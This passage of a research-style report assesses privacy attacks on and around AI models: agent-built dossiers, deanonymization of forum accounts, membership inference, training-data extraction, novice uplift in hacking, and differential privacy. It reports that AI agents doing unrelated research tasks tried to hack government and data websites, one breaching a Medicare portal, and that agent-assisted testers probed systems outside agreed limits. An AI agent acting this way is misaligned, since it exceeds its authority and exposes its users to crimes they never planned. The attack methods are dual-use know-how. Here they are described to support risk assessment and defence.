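| Wu and colleagues, InferPilot | Chose data, model designs and settings, ran the attacks and wrote reports | Attack programs, closely matching data, candidate models, written guidance and the services to attack |
| Dawson and colleagues, AIRTBench | Wrote and ran its own code to solve puzzles, five of them about inversion | Puzzle descriptions, starter code, hidden answers and a check that rejected wrong ones |
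| Tran and colleagues, AutoMIA (Emory) | Invented, programmed and tested 100 ways of scoring membership | Labelled members and non-members, the target model's outputs, the testing code and a final check by hand |
| Liu and colleagues, AutoMIA (Singapore) | Invented, programmed and refined scoring methods over ten rounds | Labelled members and non-members, and the target model's detailed output scores |
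| Duarte and colleagues, RECAP | Compared extracted passages with the originals, wrote hints and tried again | The real text of every passage |
| Ye and colleagues, generated data | No agent ran the attacks, but generative AI made the missing data | The attack methods, and all the work of running them and judging the results |

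## Attacks that go around the model

Someone who wants to find out where a person lives, or whether they are having an affair, doesn't need a model's training data if the answer is scattered across the web. Most people have been safe from this because nobody would spend days looking. Privacy researchers call this protection practical obscurity. In 2026, two studies by overlapping teams measured how much of the search effort AI agents remove. In separate incidents, agents probed websites for weaknesses while doing ordinary research tasks.

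### Profiling a named person

Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that compiles dossiers on people from publicly accessible online sources. All the subjects had volunteered. Antipov (2026) reports on a Russian security news site, in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, that the agent started with a name and enough extra detail to rule out other people with the same name. It could search social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, but not closed government or company systems. The databases included services that search data from past leaks, so some of the accessible information was never meant to be public.

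The team compiled dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire. The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate of how long a person would need to do the same work was 30 hours, which would cost about $2,160 at the $72 an hour that the professionals in the next test charged on average. This figure is weaker than the others because the volunteers were guessing, and most had presumably never done such work.

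A direct comparison gives better evidence on cost. The researchers hired three professional private investigators and wrote 88 questions about the families, relationships, homes and other personal details of seven of the volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

| Who answered | Average cost per volunteer | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
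| Investigators, in about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, on a small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, on a larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The paper's headline claim, that agents match professionals at 18 times lower cost, comes from the first two rows. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. But the sample was only seven people, each accounting for about a seventh of the questions, so one volunteer with an unusual online history could shift the scores a lot. The investigators also couldn't interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources, as they might in a real case.

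Even if the true saving were half as large, it would change who is worth investigating. At the prices in the table, investigating 10,000 people would cost $2.84 million by hand and $160,000 with the agent. The saving matters less to a stalker interested in one person, because many people could already afford $284. But the stalker would no longer have to explain the request to a professional who might refuse.

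### What the volunteers learned about themselves

The agent pieced together the dates of one volunteer's relationships and found that two had overlapped, exposing an affair the volunteer had thought was well hidden. Another volunteer's dossier contained a home address that the volunteer believed was nowhere online. Other dossiers revealed an anonymous social media account, an unpublicised family tie to a senior military figure, and a relative in a psychiatric institution. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, one dossier described a father's disappearance years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know about.

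Relatives and acquaintances had posted some of this material, so people can't prevent such a dossier just by being careful about what they post themselves. The relatives in the dossiers also hadn't volunteered.

Of the volunteers who answered the questionnaire, 27% thought the information could do serious harm to themselves or people close to them. The median volunteer found 11 items surprising. The two press accounts disagree about another result. Antipov reports that about 80% of volunteers considered at least one fact extremely hard to find, while 爱范儿 reports that 80% were shocked by at least one. Only Antipov's version concerns the agent's skill.

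The dossiers also contained mistakes, and about 97% of volunteers found at least one. When the researchers checked 20 dossiers closely, they found that about 3% of the statements were false, and they couldn't settle another 2% or so. In one case, the agent mistook a family cat with its own Facebook page for the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. Assessors thought 13% of the false statements could cause significant harm.

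For example, a dossier that made 200 separate claims about one person would contain six false ones, and there would be roughly an even chance that at least one of the six was seriously damaging. A buyer would have little reason to doubt a damaging claim, since nearly all the other claims would be true.

The researchers also tested whether planting false information could protect someone. With one volunteer's cooperation, they thanked an invented girlfriend in a research paper and altered details such as the volunteer's birth year and home town on social media. The agent's dossier described the changes as deliberate light obfuscation. The invented girlfriend made the agent spend 5% more on checking, and the other changes had no effect. The test covered only one person and one set of decoys, so a more thorough effort might work better, but few people would manage even this much.

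The team withheld the agent because of the risk of misuse. They want AI companies to treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse and test for it before releasing a model, as the companies do for cyberattacks. In the questionnaire, 42% of volunteers said AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% said the assistants should usually help.

### Linking an anonymous account to a person

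Paleka and colleagues started with a name, but an attacker can also start with an anonymous account and try to find out whose it is. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) traces research on this problem back to well before language models. Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to named profiles on the film site IMDb. These methods needed tidy data, such as a table of ratings, and couldn't use ordinary posts.

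Language models removed that restriction in stages. Staab and colleagues showed that the models could guess a writer's location, occupation and income from posts, and a later system of four cooperating agents made such guesses with 85% to 92% accuracy. The guessed traits did not by themselves identify the writer, so in the later study people still had to look for the matching person by hand.

Lermen and colleagues automated the last step too. In their first test, they gave an agent with web access written descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The researchers knew who the users were because all of them had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. The agent cost between $1 and $4 per person.

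They also tested the agent on people whose identities were really meant to be hidden. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect them. The researchers ran the agent on the 33 who had talked about their past research. By the researchers' judgement, it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Nobody could confirm the nine, and the paper doesn't name them.

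For larger tests, the team used a fixed sequence of steps instead of a free-roaming agent. Language models summarised each account, drew up a shortlist of similar ones, and judged which, if any, belonged to the same person. They tested this on three datasets:

- Hacker News and LinkedIn. For each of 987 LinkedIn profiles, the system looked for the same person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News.
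- Film discussions on Reddit. The researchers split 9,781 users' comments into those in the main film forum and those in smaller ones, and the system had to pair them up again, using only each user's opinions of films to find candidates.
- Reddit users over time. They split 5,000 users' comments into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and mixed in 5,000 other accounts as decoys.

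They measured recall, the share of accounts with a true match that the system linked correctly, and precision, the share of its guesses that were right. Precision is the same as the share of correct accusations in the earlier discussion of membership inference. The table shows recall when the system was strict enough to reach 99% precision. The older method is an adapted version of the Netflix attack.

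| Dataset | Recall with language models | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News and LinkedIn | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Film discussions on Reddit | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users over time | About a third | Close to 0% |

On the first dataset, that amounts to about 445 people correctly linked and four or five mistakes. The higher figure in the abstract, up to 68% recall at 90% precision compared with almost none for older methods, is a best case. On the film dataset, recall at the same precision was 8.5%, and it was higher for people who had written more. The system linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of comments, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

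### How far the deanonymization results carry over

People who put their LinkedIn address on their forum profile probably aren't trying hard to stay anonymous, and they may reveal more in their posts than people who are. Two halves of one person's Reddit history are also more alike than a main account and a secret one. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall could therefore be lower in real use. They expect precision to fall less, because a careful attacker has no reason to make riskier guesses about strangers than about test subjects.

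That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how many accounts have a match to find. In the tests above, every account had one. The researchers also estimated that if only 1 in 10,000 accounts had a match, a simpler version of the system would still link about 9% of those accounts at 90% precision. In membership inference, by contrast, most accusations are wrong when members are rare.

But they had only 5,000 accounts without a match to test on. A single false match among them would have cut precision to about 4%, so they must have based the estimate on a setting that produced none. If the true rate were one false match per 2,000 such accounts, only about 2% of guesses would be right, but a test of this size would still show no false matches about 8% of the time. The result for 1 in 10,000 is therefore much less certain than the results in the table.

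The number of candidates matters less. At 90% precision, recall on the first dataset fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to about 55% with 89,000, and the researchers project roughly 45% with a million.

The models may also have seen some of these posts in training. The team suspects that most developers train on Reddit and Hacker News, though not on LinkedIn. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because letting the same model reason for longer raised its recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1% on the first dataset.

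Like Paleka and colleagues, the team withheld its code, its processed data and the agent's exact instructions. They argue that AI hasn't found clues that a skilled investigator would miss, but has made following clues cheap. They doubt that AI companies can block this use, since much of the work looks like ordinary summarising and searching. They have more hope for forums limiting how much user data outsiders can collect.

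### Agents that probe the systems holding the data

In both studies, the agents mostly assembled information that others had already exposed. An agent could also try to take records from the systems that hold them. The 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents are relevant, although the agents seem to have been looking for statistics, not facts about particular people.

In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), published by the AI research organisation Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues report finding traces of this activity in the public records of a web security service. In May and June, agents tried to break into three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. The researchers link the last two attempts to a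 group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. The agents had been given tasks unrelated to hacking, and tried to break in after ordinary ways of getting the data had failed.

None of the three attempts appears to have succeeded, though the records are incomplete. On the day the findings came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. In November 2026, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that one agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor.

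A week later, the team described more cases in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one crude, failed hacking attempt. The site's data appears to match a question about school counsellors and racial harassment in four states, which comes from a public test of web research. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those were for the figures needed to answer that question. The department said it had seen no effect on its services. Agents also tried and failed to hack Library and Archives Canada while looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, but the researchers don't confidently attribute those attempts to OpenAI. Other agents probed a long list of US federal and state sites without going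 as far as hacking. The team found no case in this data of agents reaching information that wasn't already public.

Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Rogue Agents Investigation*. Their security company, Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours examining the public evidence and found that agents had got into staging environments, where developers test website changes before publishing them. Records of some of the agents' methods had been erased or were not visible to outsiders, so the company could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

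These incidents are weak evidence that an unskilled attacker could get private records this way. The hacking attempts that researchers could examine were basic and mostly failed, and the agents were looking for school, health and trade figures. But the incidents do show that an agent may try to break into a system even if its user didn't ask it to and wouldn't know how. Someone who asks an agent for a neighbour's records could therefore end up responsible for a crime they didn't plan.

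### Compared with attacking a model

Profiling meets the first condition, reliability, better than attacks on models do. About 3% of the statements in the checked dossiers were false, while only 7.5% of the plausible email addresses that GPT-J-6B produced were real. An attacker can also check many of the facts in a dossier by opening the page they came from, which isn't possible with a string a model produces from memory. Checking the page doesn't help with facts the agent worked out for itself, such as the unpublished home address, or with an accusation that fits everything else on the page.

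Attacks that go around the model differ from attacks on the model more in what they yield than in cost. A dossier is about a person the attacker chose, while data extraction mostly yields famous or repeated text. A dossier costs about $100 and deanonymizing an account costs $1 to $4, while an InferPilot run against a small image model cost less than a dollar.

These attacks differ most from membership inference in what the attacker must already have. Profiling starts from a name and deanonymization from a public account, while membership inference needs the person's record. Specialists built and ran the agents in both studies, and neither team tested them with unskilled users. Their systems aren't available to download, and a commercial assistant may refuse the job. The Hacker News test suggests that these obstacles are modest, since the agent that named 226 people was a commercial model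 with web search, working from a written description.

Extracting a fact from a model is more useful to an attacker when the fact isn't available elsewhere. The web is usually a better source for a home address, a past relationship or the owner of an anonymous account, so a developer who removes every email signature from a training set doesn't make those people much harder to find. (Anyone who compiles such profiles has legal duties of their own.) But an agent with a $100 budget will probably find nothing about a diagnosis in a clinic's files if the patient has never mentioned it online and nobody has leaked it. The clinic's model may then be the only place outside the clinic to learn it.

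## Estimating the risk from an unskilled attacker: three worked cases

When private information exists only in an organisation's files, the risk from its model depends on the kind of model and who can use it. The table applies the four conditions to three common kinds, using the closest published tests. Specialists ran all the tests, and none targeted a real company's private records.

| | Image classifier that returns output probabilities | Language model fine-tuned on an organisation's messages | General chatbot that returns only text |
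|---|---|---|---|
| Closest test | Wu and colleagues: an agent attacked 20 research services | Borkar and colleagues: a model fine-tuned on Enron emails. Makhlouf and colleagues: open models whose training data included those emails | Ahmed and colleagues: four chatbots from 2025 and 13 books |
| Success | 82.2% accuracy in membership inference | 4.6% of passages completed exactly (Borkar). At best, 7.5% of plausible email addresses were real (Makhlouf) | 4.0% to 95.8% of one *Harry Potter* book, but 10% or less in most other tests |
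| Cost | $0.63 in agent fees per run | About 43 minutes of graphics-processor time per 5,000 prompts (Makhlouf) | $1.37 to $119.97 for the *Harry Potter* book |
| What the attacker must bring | The photograph in question and a collection of similar ones | The opening of a message, or a way to tell real details from invented ones | The opening of the book and a copy to check against |
| What the result is worth | Little, unless being in the training data is sensitive | Possibly a customer's or colleague's private details | A book that anyone can buy |
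| How the test differs from the case | Small, overfitted models, with attack programs and matching data supplied | The attacker had the openings (Borkar), or the emails were a tiny part of the training data (Makhlouf) | Famous text instead of private records, and older chatbots |

### The image classifier

The 82.2% is an average over services on which the agent's accuracy ranged from 71.1% to 91.8%. It overstates the accuracy an attacker could expect, because Wu and colleagues counted the agent's most accurate result on each service. An outsider who didn't know which photographs were in the training data couldn't be sure which result that was. The $0.63 covers only the language model behind the agent, so the attacker would also have to pay for computing time and any queries the service charges for.

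Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a photograph was in the training data. If the attack's false positive and false negative rates are equal, a positive result raises that probability to about 82%. If the attacker instead screens people at random, most of the accusations will be false, as in the earlier calculation for InferPilot.

A service trained with ordinary care would leak much less. In Jebreel and colleagues' tests, LiRA, a stronger attack, identified only about 20 to 55 of 25,000 training photographs when set to produce almost no false positives. A classifier of products or animals is therefore a low priority for testing. A classifier trained on a few thousand patients' scans deserves a proper test, because a small training set makes overfitting more likely and knowing that someone is in it could reveal a diagnosis. Even then, the attacker needs the patient's scan,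 which few people have.

### The model fine-tuned on messages

Borkar and colleagues' test used data similar to this case's but gave the attacker the opening of every email. Other research on fine-tuned models gives the attacker similar help. *CTIGuardian* (2025) assumes an attacker with a redacted copy of the training text. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) assumes one who knows half of each question-and-answer pair. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that such tests often assume that both the original and the fine-tuned weights are public. A stranger using a company's chatbot through its website has none of this information or access.

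Makhlouf and colleagues' test is closer to the stranger's position, but it probably understates the leakage. The Enron emails were a small part of an enormous training set, while a company's messages might make up most of a fine-tuning set, which developers often train on several times. We can't tell from these tests how much more would leak.

This is still the most worrying of the three cases, because the data is private and the people who already have part of a record often have a motive to extract the rest. The tests on booking bots showed that extraction can work much better for such people. An agent could do the programming for them, and they might also be able to check the result.

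An assessor should also find out whether the company trained its chatbot on the messages or connected it to a database that it searches when someone asks a question. Many chatbots use such a database, and the messages in it can leak even if the model has memorized nothing. Makhlouf and colleagues tested whether an outsider could tell if a particular document was in the database by asking about one part of the document and comparing the answer with the rest. The AUC ranged from 0.577 on a set of trivia questions to 0.895 on questions about Wikipedia passages. The attack has the same practical drawback as AutoMIA, because it needed examples of documents known to be in the database and others known not to be.

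### The general chatbot

Extracting books from a model doesn't expose anyone's private life, and extraction rarely recovers details that occur only a few times in the training data. An attacker who wants to know about a named person would do better to use an agent that searches the web.

Passwords and access keys that programmers have accidentally published are a possible exception. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers extracted API keys, which let programs log in to online services, from commercial platforms. The researchers masked the keys and didn't use any of them to access a service. A working key can be worth money, and its owner may not know it is exposed. An attacker therefore has more reason to try a chatbot for keys than for phone numbers, which are often easier to find elsewhere.

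### Do agents remove the need for skill?

Wu and colleagues "anticipate" that agents like theirs could help non-experts, but neither their tests nor the other agent studies involved unskilled users. The best evidence on beginners comes from computer security, and it changed a great deal within a year.

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. They gave half of 157 participants access to leading AI models and asked everyone to complete three simulated multi-step attacks. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, and the effects on completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices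 and 5 points among technical participants. AI helped novices most with the opening questions, so it may mainly have helped them get started.

A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved them all in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no real security knowledge, and they had to step in only when a program froze. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That seems likely, but it is an inference, because the researchers ran the agent themselves. The models had also improved since the trial, in which participants used chatbots, so we can't tell whether the better models or the switch to an agent mattered more.

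Results from hacking contests suggest that beginners do worse when they have to steer the AI themselves. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 participants in a 24-hour contest, 22 of whom had little or no knowledge of the subject. All of them had an AI assistant, so there was no comparison group without one. The less expert participants tended to write vague requests and repeat them in the hope of a better answer, though some solved challenges they couldn't have attempted without the AI. The best AI agent, working alone, scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points at a cost of $96.32, which would have put it second among the human teams.

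IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a larger contest run by the security training company Hack The Box, with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 without. Experienced teams did better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. This was not a controlled trial, so the teams may have differed in other ways. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* notes that entry-level users may not know enough to check the AI's output.

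Even people described as novices can have useful skills. The novice in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) was one of the researchers, a student who had never hacked anything but had about six years' experience in IT systems work. She found that an AI agent gave her structure and guidance, but the study followed her for almost a year. An unskilled attacker in the sense used here would start with much less experience.

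Contestants in hacking contests also find out when an answer is correct, as in the AIRTBench puzzles, while someone running a privacy attack has to interpret the result alone. InferPilot's plain-language reports might help, but Wu and colleagues didn't test whether a lay reader would draw the right conclusion from them. Agents probably remove most of the need to write code, but none of these studies shows that an attacker using them can do without judgement.

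### Criminal use

Researchers carried out all the extractions, membership tests and inversions described so far, so the results show that these attacks are possible but don't measure how often criminals try them. Aguirre and colleagues mention that real misuse of AI for cyberattacks has begun, but those attacks involve breaking into computer systems, not recovering a model's training data.

Criminal attacks on models would be hard to detect. Someone who attacks a downloaded model leaves no trace with its developer, and a person whose phone number leaks may never learn how it got out. A lack of reported cases would therefore be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

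### What makes attacks easier or harder to attempt

Published code makes attacks easier. Makhlouf and colleagues put their code in a public repository. The InferPilot paper is less clear, because it says both that its code is public and that the team will vet anyone who asks for it.

Commercial testing products remove even the need to handle code. Dreadnode's *Traditional ML Red Teaming* describes one that includes a version of LiRA. To run its membership test, the user needs records already known to be in or out of the training data, ideally a few hundred of each, which an outsider would rarely have.

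Refusals make attacks harder, mainly for people using mainstream chatbots. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of the participants with AI met a refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants called refusals the most frustrating part of using AI, but the agents working alone in the same contest didn't have this problem. Identity checks on accounts could help a provider trace someone who misuses its service, but they don't affect people who run an open-weight model themselves.

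Withholding tools delays attackers. The teams that built the profiling and deanonymization agents didn't release them, and Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. But Sperisen and colleagues solved all their challenges with models that anyone could use.

### Common mistakes in assessing the risk

Treating an average as the risk to each person is a common mistake. Across all their runs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 2.1% of the Enron email addresses, but 83% of the recovered addresses were among the fifth that occurred most often. A company that reported only the 2.1% would overstate the risk to most people and greatly understate it for the few whose details appear very often, such as a receptionist whose signature is on thousands of messages.

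Assessors can also mistake a failed test for proof of safety. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to test the security of a simulated network. They paired participants by experience and gave one person in each pair an AI agent. Of those with AI, 65% found weaknesses in the internal part of the network, compared with 15% of those without it. The same agent, working alone, never got into the internal network, although it scored 76 overall, above the average of 65.95 for people with AI. An assessor who had run only the agent might have concluded that the internal network was secure. Similarly, if an agent fails to extract anything from a fine-tuned model, the developer learns only that this agent failed within this budget.

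In Yu and colleagues' study, 15 of the 20 people with an agent tested systems outside the agreed limits, compared with two of the 20 without one. An auditor who uses an agent to run a privacy test should therefore check what it connects to.

A third mistake is to rely on tests of older agents, which can appear in recent papers. The InferPilot paper came out in July 2026, but its main results used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Sperisen and colleagues' results show how quickly a finding that AI offers little help can become outdated. Age matters less for findings about the target model. If a developer measured how much a model had memorized and hasn't changed the model since, the measurement is still valid, and only the estimate of who could exploit that memorization needs updating.

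## Training with differential privacy

Measuring a model's leakage shows only what today's attacks can extract, and next year's agents may extract more. Differential privacy limits what any attacker could learn about a single record, even with attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, the limit can be so loose that it guarantees little, and tight limits make models noticeably worse.

### The definition

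Suppose a clinic trains a model twice, once with a patient's record and once without it. Training involves chance, so each attempt could produce many different models. Training is differentially private if every possible result is nearly as likely with the record as without it. Someone who studies the finished model then can't be confident that the patient's record was in the data.

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula. For any set S of possible results:

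P(result in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the record) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much the probability of a result can differ with and without a given record. At epsilon 1, a result can be at most 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it, and the same limit applies in reverse. The factor is 7.4 at epsilon 2 and about 3,000 at epsilon 8. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and developers usually set it far below 1 divided by the number of records.

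### How private training works

Ordinary training adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples. The usual private version, DP-SGD, alters the procedure as follows:

1. Draw each batch at random, so that an attacker can't know when the training used a particular example.
2. Work out separately how each example would change the weights. This is the example's influence.
3. Cap the influence. If an example would change the weights by more than a fixed amount, shrink its change to that amount.
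4. Add up the capped changes, add random noise in proportion to the cap, and update the weights.
5. Record how much privacy the step has used. Every step reveals a little more, so epsilon grows during training. For this reason NIST advises developers to tune the number of steps.

Google used this method for VaultGemma, a language model it released in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report training for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. The typical size of the noise was 0.61 times the most that one sequence could contribute. This noise is enough to blur one sequence's effect but barely disturbs a pattern that thousands of sequences share. Random batches also helped protect privacy, because with 13 trillion tokens of training text, a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch.

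### Why a tireless agent doesn't weaken the guarantee

The formula covers every set of possible models, including the set on which a particular attack would answer "this patient was in the data". So if training is differentially private, no attack can distinguish between the patient being in the data and not being in it better than the formula allows. This holds whether a specialist or an agent runs the attack, however long it takes, and even if the attacker has the weights and knows every other record.

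Persistence helps an attacker only if they can check their guesses. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves a limit on extraction that holds for any number of prompts, even if the attacker adapts each one to the previous answers. The limit does, however, depend on how many guesses the attacker is allowed. Even without consulting the model, an agent that can try 100 PINs on a locked account is 100 times as likely to succeed as one that can try a single PIN, and the limit rises accordingly.

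### What different values of epsilon allow

For membership inference, the formula means that the hit rate is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus delta. For rebuilding a secret that someone could guess with probability p without the model, Liu and colleagues quote a ceiling of e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p), plus delta. The table applies both formulas, leaving out delta:

| What the attacker attempts | Without the model | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 8 |
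|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a member at 1% false alarms | 1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | No useful limit |
| Rebuild a secret with a million equally likely values | 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 0.3% |
| Rebuild a random four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 23% |
| Rebuild a birthday (day and month) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 89% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually do much worse. If an agent gets 100 guesses at the million-value secret, its maximum chance of success rises to the values in the next row down, 0.07% at epsilon 2 and 23% at epsilon 8.

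Even with a strict epsilon, a model can strengthen an attacker's existing suspicion. Differential privacy limits how much the model can change the odds, so someone who starts out 50% sure that an ex-partner was a patient could end up 73% sure at epsilon 1 and 88% sure at epsilon 2.

At epsilon 8 the table is too pessimistic because it relies on a single pair of epsilon and delta. A DP-SGD training run satisfies many such pairs at once, and together they give a much tighter limit. Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, recommends summarising them all in one number, μ. An attacker can then do no better than someone who sees a single value drawn from one of two bell curves, centred μ standard deviations apart, and has to say which curve it came from.

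In Kulynych's example, a run with epsilon 8 and a delta of 10⁻⁵ has a μ of 1.57. With 1% false alarms, that caps the hit rate at about 22%. The chance of rebuilding the PIN falls from 23% to 1.6%. Epsilon alone can also mislead people who compare models. With bell-curve noise, training at epsilon 6 and a delta of 10⁻⁵ is less private than training at epsilon 8 and a delta of 10⁻⁹. An assessor should ask for μ, or at least for delta.

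### What it costs in quality

VaultGemma has 1 billion weights and was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start when Google released it. Its epsilon is at most 2 and its delta at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 780 words. Sinha and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had the same three models write encyclopedia articles and used an automatic checker to compare the claims with Wikipedia. The last two rows show the average share of claims the checker judged correct.

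| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims, AI articles | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

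Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefits from newer training methods, so privacy may not explain its whole lead over VaultGemma. But Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mix of text as VaultGemma and has about twice as many weights, also did clearly better than it on the articles.

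In return, VaultGemma appears to have memorized very little. The team gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the ordinary Gemma models they tested had memorized some of the passages.

Private training makes a model worse at learning rare facts, whether or not they are sensitive. Ramesh and colleagues tried to teach GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even when every fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. When they fine-tuned a larger model on recent articles, the private versions made more false statements rather than just omitting facts. If a clinic trained a model this way, the protection that keeps out a patient's phone number could also keep out a side effect that only a few files mention, and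 the model might invent something in its place.

Differential privacy should reduce accuracy less when a developer fine-tunes a model that has already learned general language from public text. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) reported 87.8% accuracy at epsilon 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found much larger losses on the same test at epsilon 5. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 73.8%, and Llama 3.2 1B's from 78.8% to 47.4%, where guessing would score about 33%. Noor's team used the same settings for private and ordinary training, with only 64 examples in a batch, and Sinha and colleagues call large batches a necessity for private training. A developer who tuned the settings would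 therefore probably lose less accuracy.

### Does it stop leaks in practice?

Noor and colleagues also planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data, repeating each between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 2 2B revealed 47% of the details that appeared five times and 88% of those that appeared ten times. Capping each example's influence without adding noise helped at first, but Llama 3.2 1B still revealed every detail that appeared 50 times. When training also added noise, at epsilon 5, the four models revealed nothing in 9,600 attempts. Sampling ten answers for each detail didn't change that, nor did loosening epsilon to 8. Noor and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still extract something.

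The test also shows that protection doesn't carry over from one stage of training to the next. When the team fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, it leaked 46% of the details that appeared 50 times. Sinha and colleagues point out that private fine-tuning also doesn't remove anything the model memorized earlier.

### One sequence or one person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence, but one person can appear in many sequences. A simple rule is to multiply epsilon by the number of sequences. For a patient whose letters fill 20 sequences, epsilon rises from 2 to 40, which is practically no guarantee. Google's team also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. For a secret in a document sampled seven times, epsilon would be 14. If an attacker would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing that secret, the maximum chance of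 reconstructing it would rise from 7 in a million to about 55%.

Multiplying epsilon by the number of copies gives a worst case. Che and colleagues prove, for a related measure of memorization, that this overstates the effect of repetition. In Noor and colleagues' test, a detail repeated 50 times had a formal epsilon of 250, yet their attacks extracted no details. That is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they tried, so a developer couldn't present it as a guarantee.

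A better approach is to protect each person instead of each sequence. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, covers these "user-level" methods, which limit the combined influence of everything one person contributed. This usually reduces accuracy more than protecting single sequences does. User-level methods suit a clinic, which knows which letters belong to which patient, but the developer of a general chatbot can't sort the web by person. Even in company email, grouping messages by sender wouldn't fully protect a phone number that colleagues keep quoting in their replies.

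### The proof that differential privacy doesn't limit extraction

Liu and colleagues' proof, mentioned earlier, covers differential privacy as well as low membership scores. They argue that differential privacy limits how much a record raises the chance that a model produces a passage, while someone worried about extraction cares about the final chance. If a model would produce a passage 40% of the time without having seen the record, the formula allows that to rise to 83% at epsilon 2.

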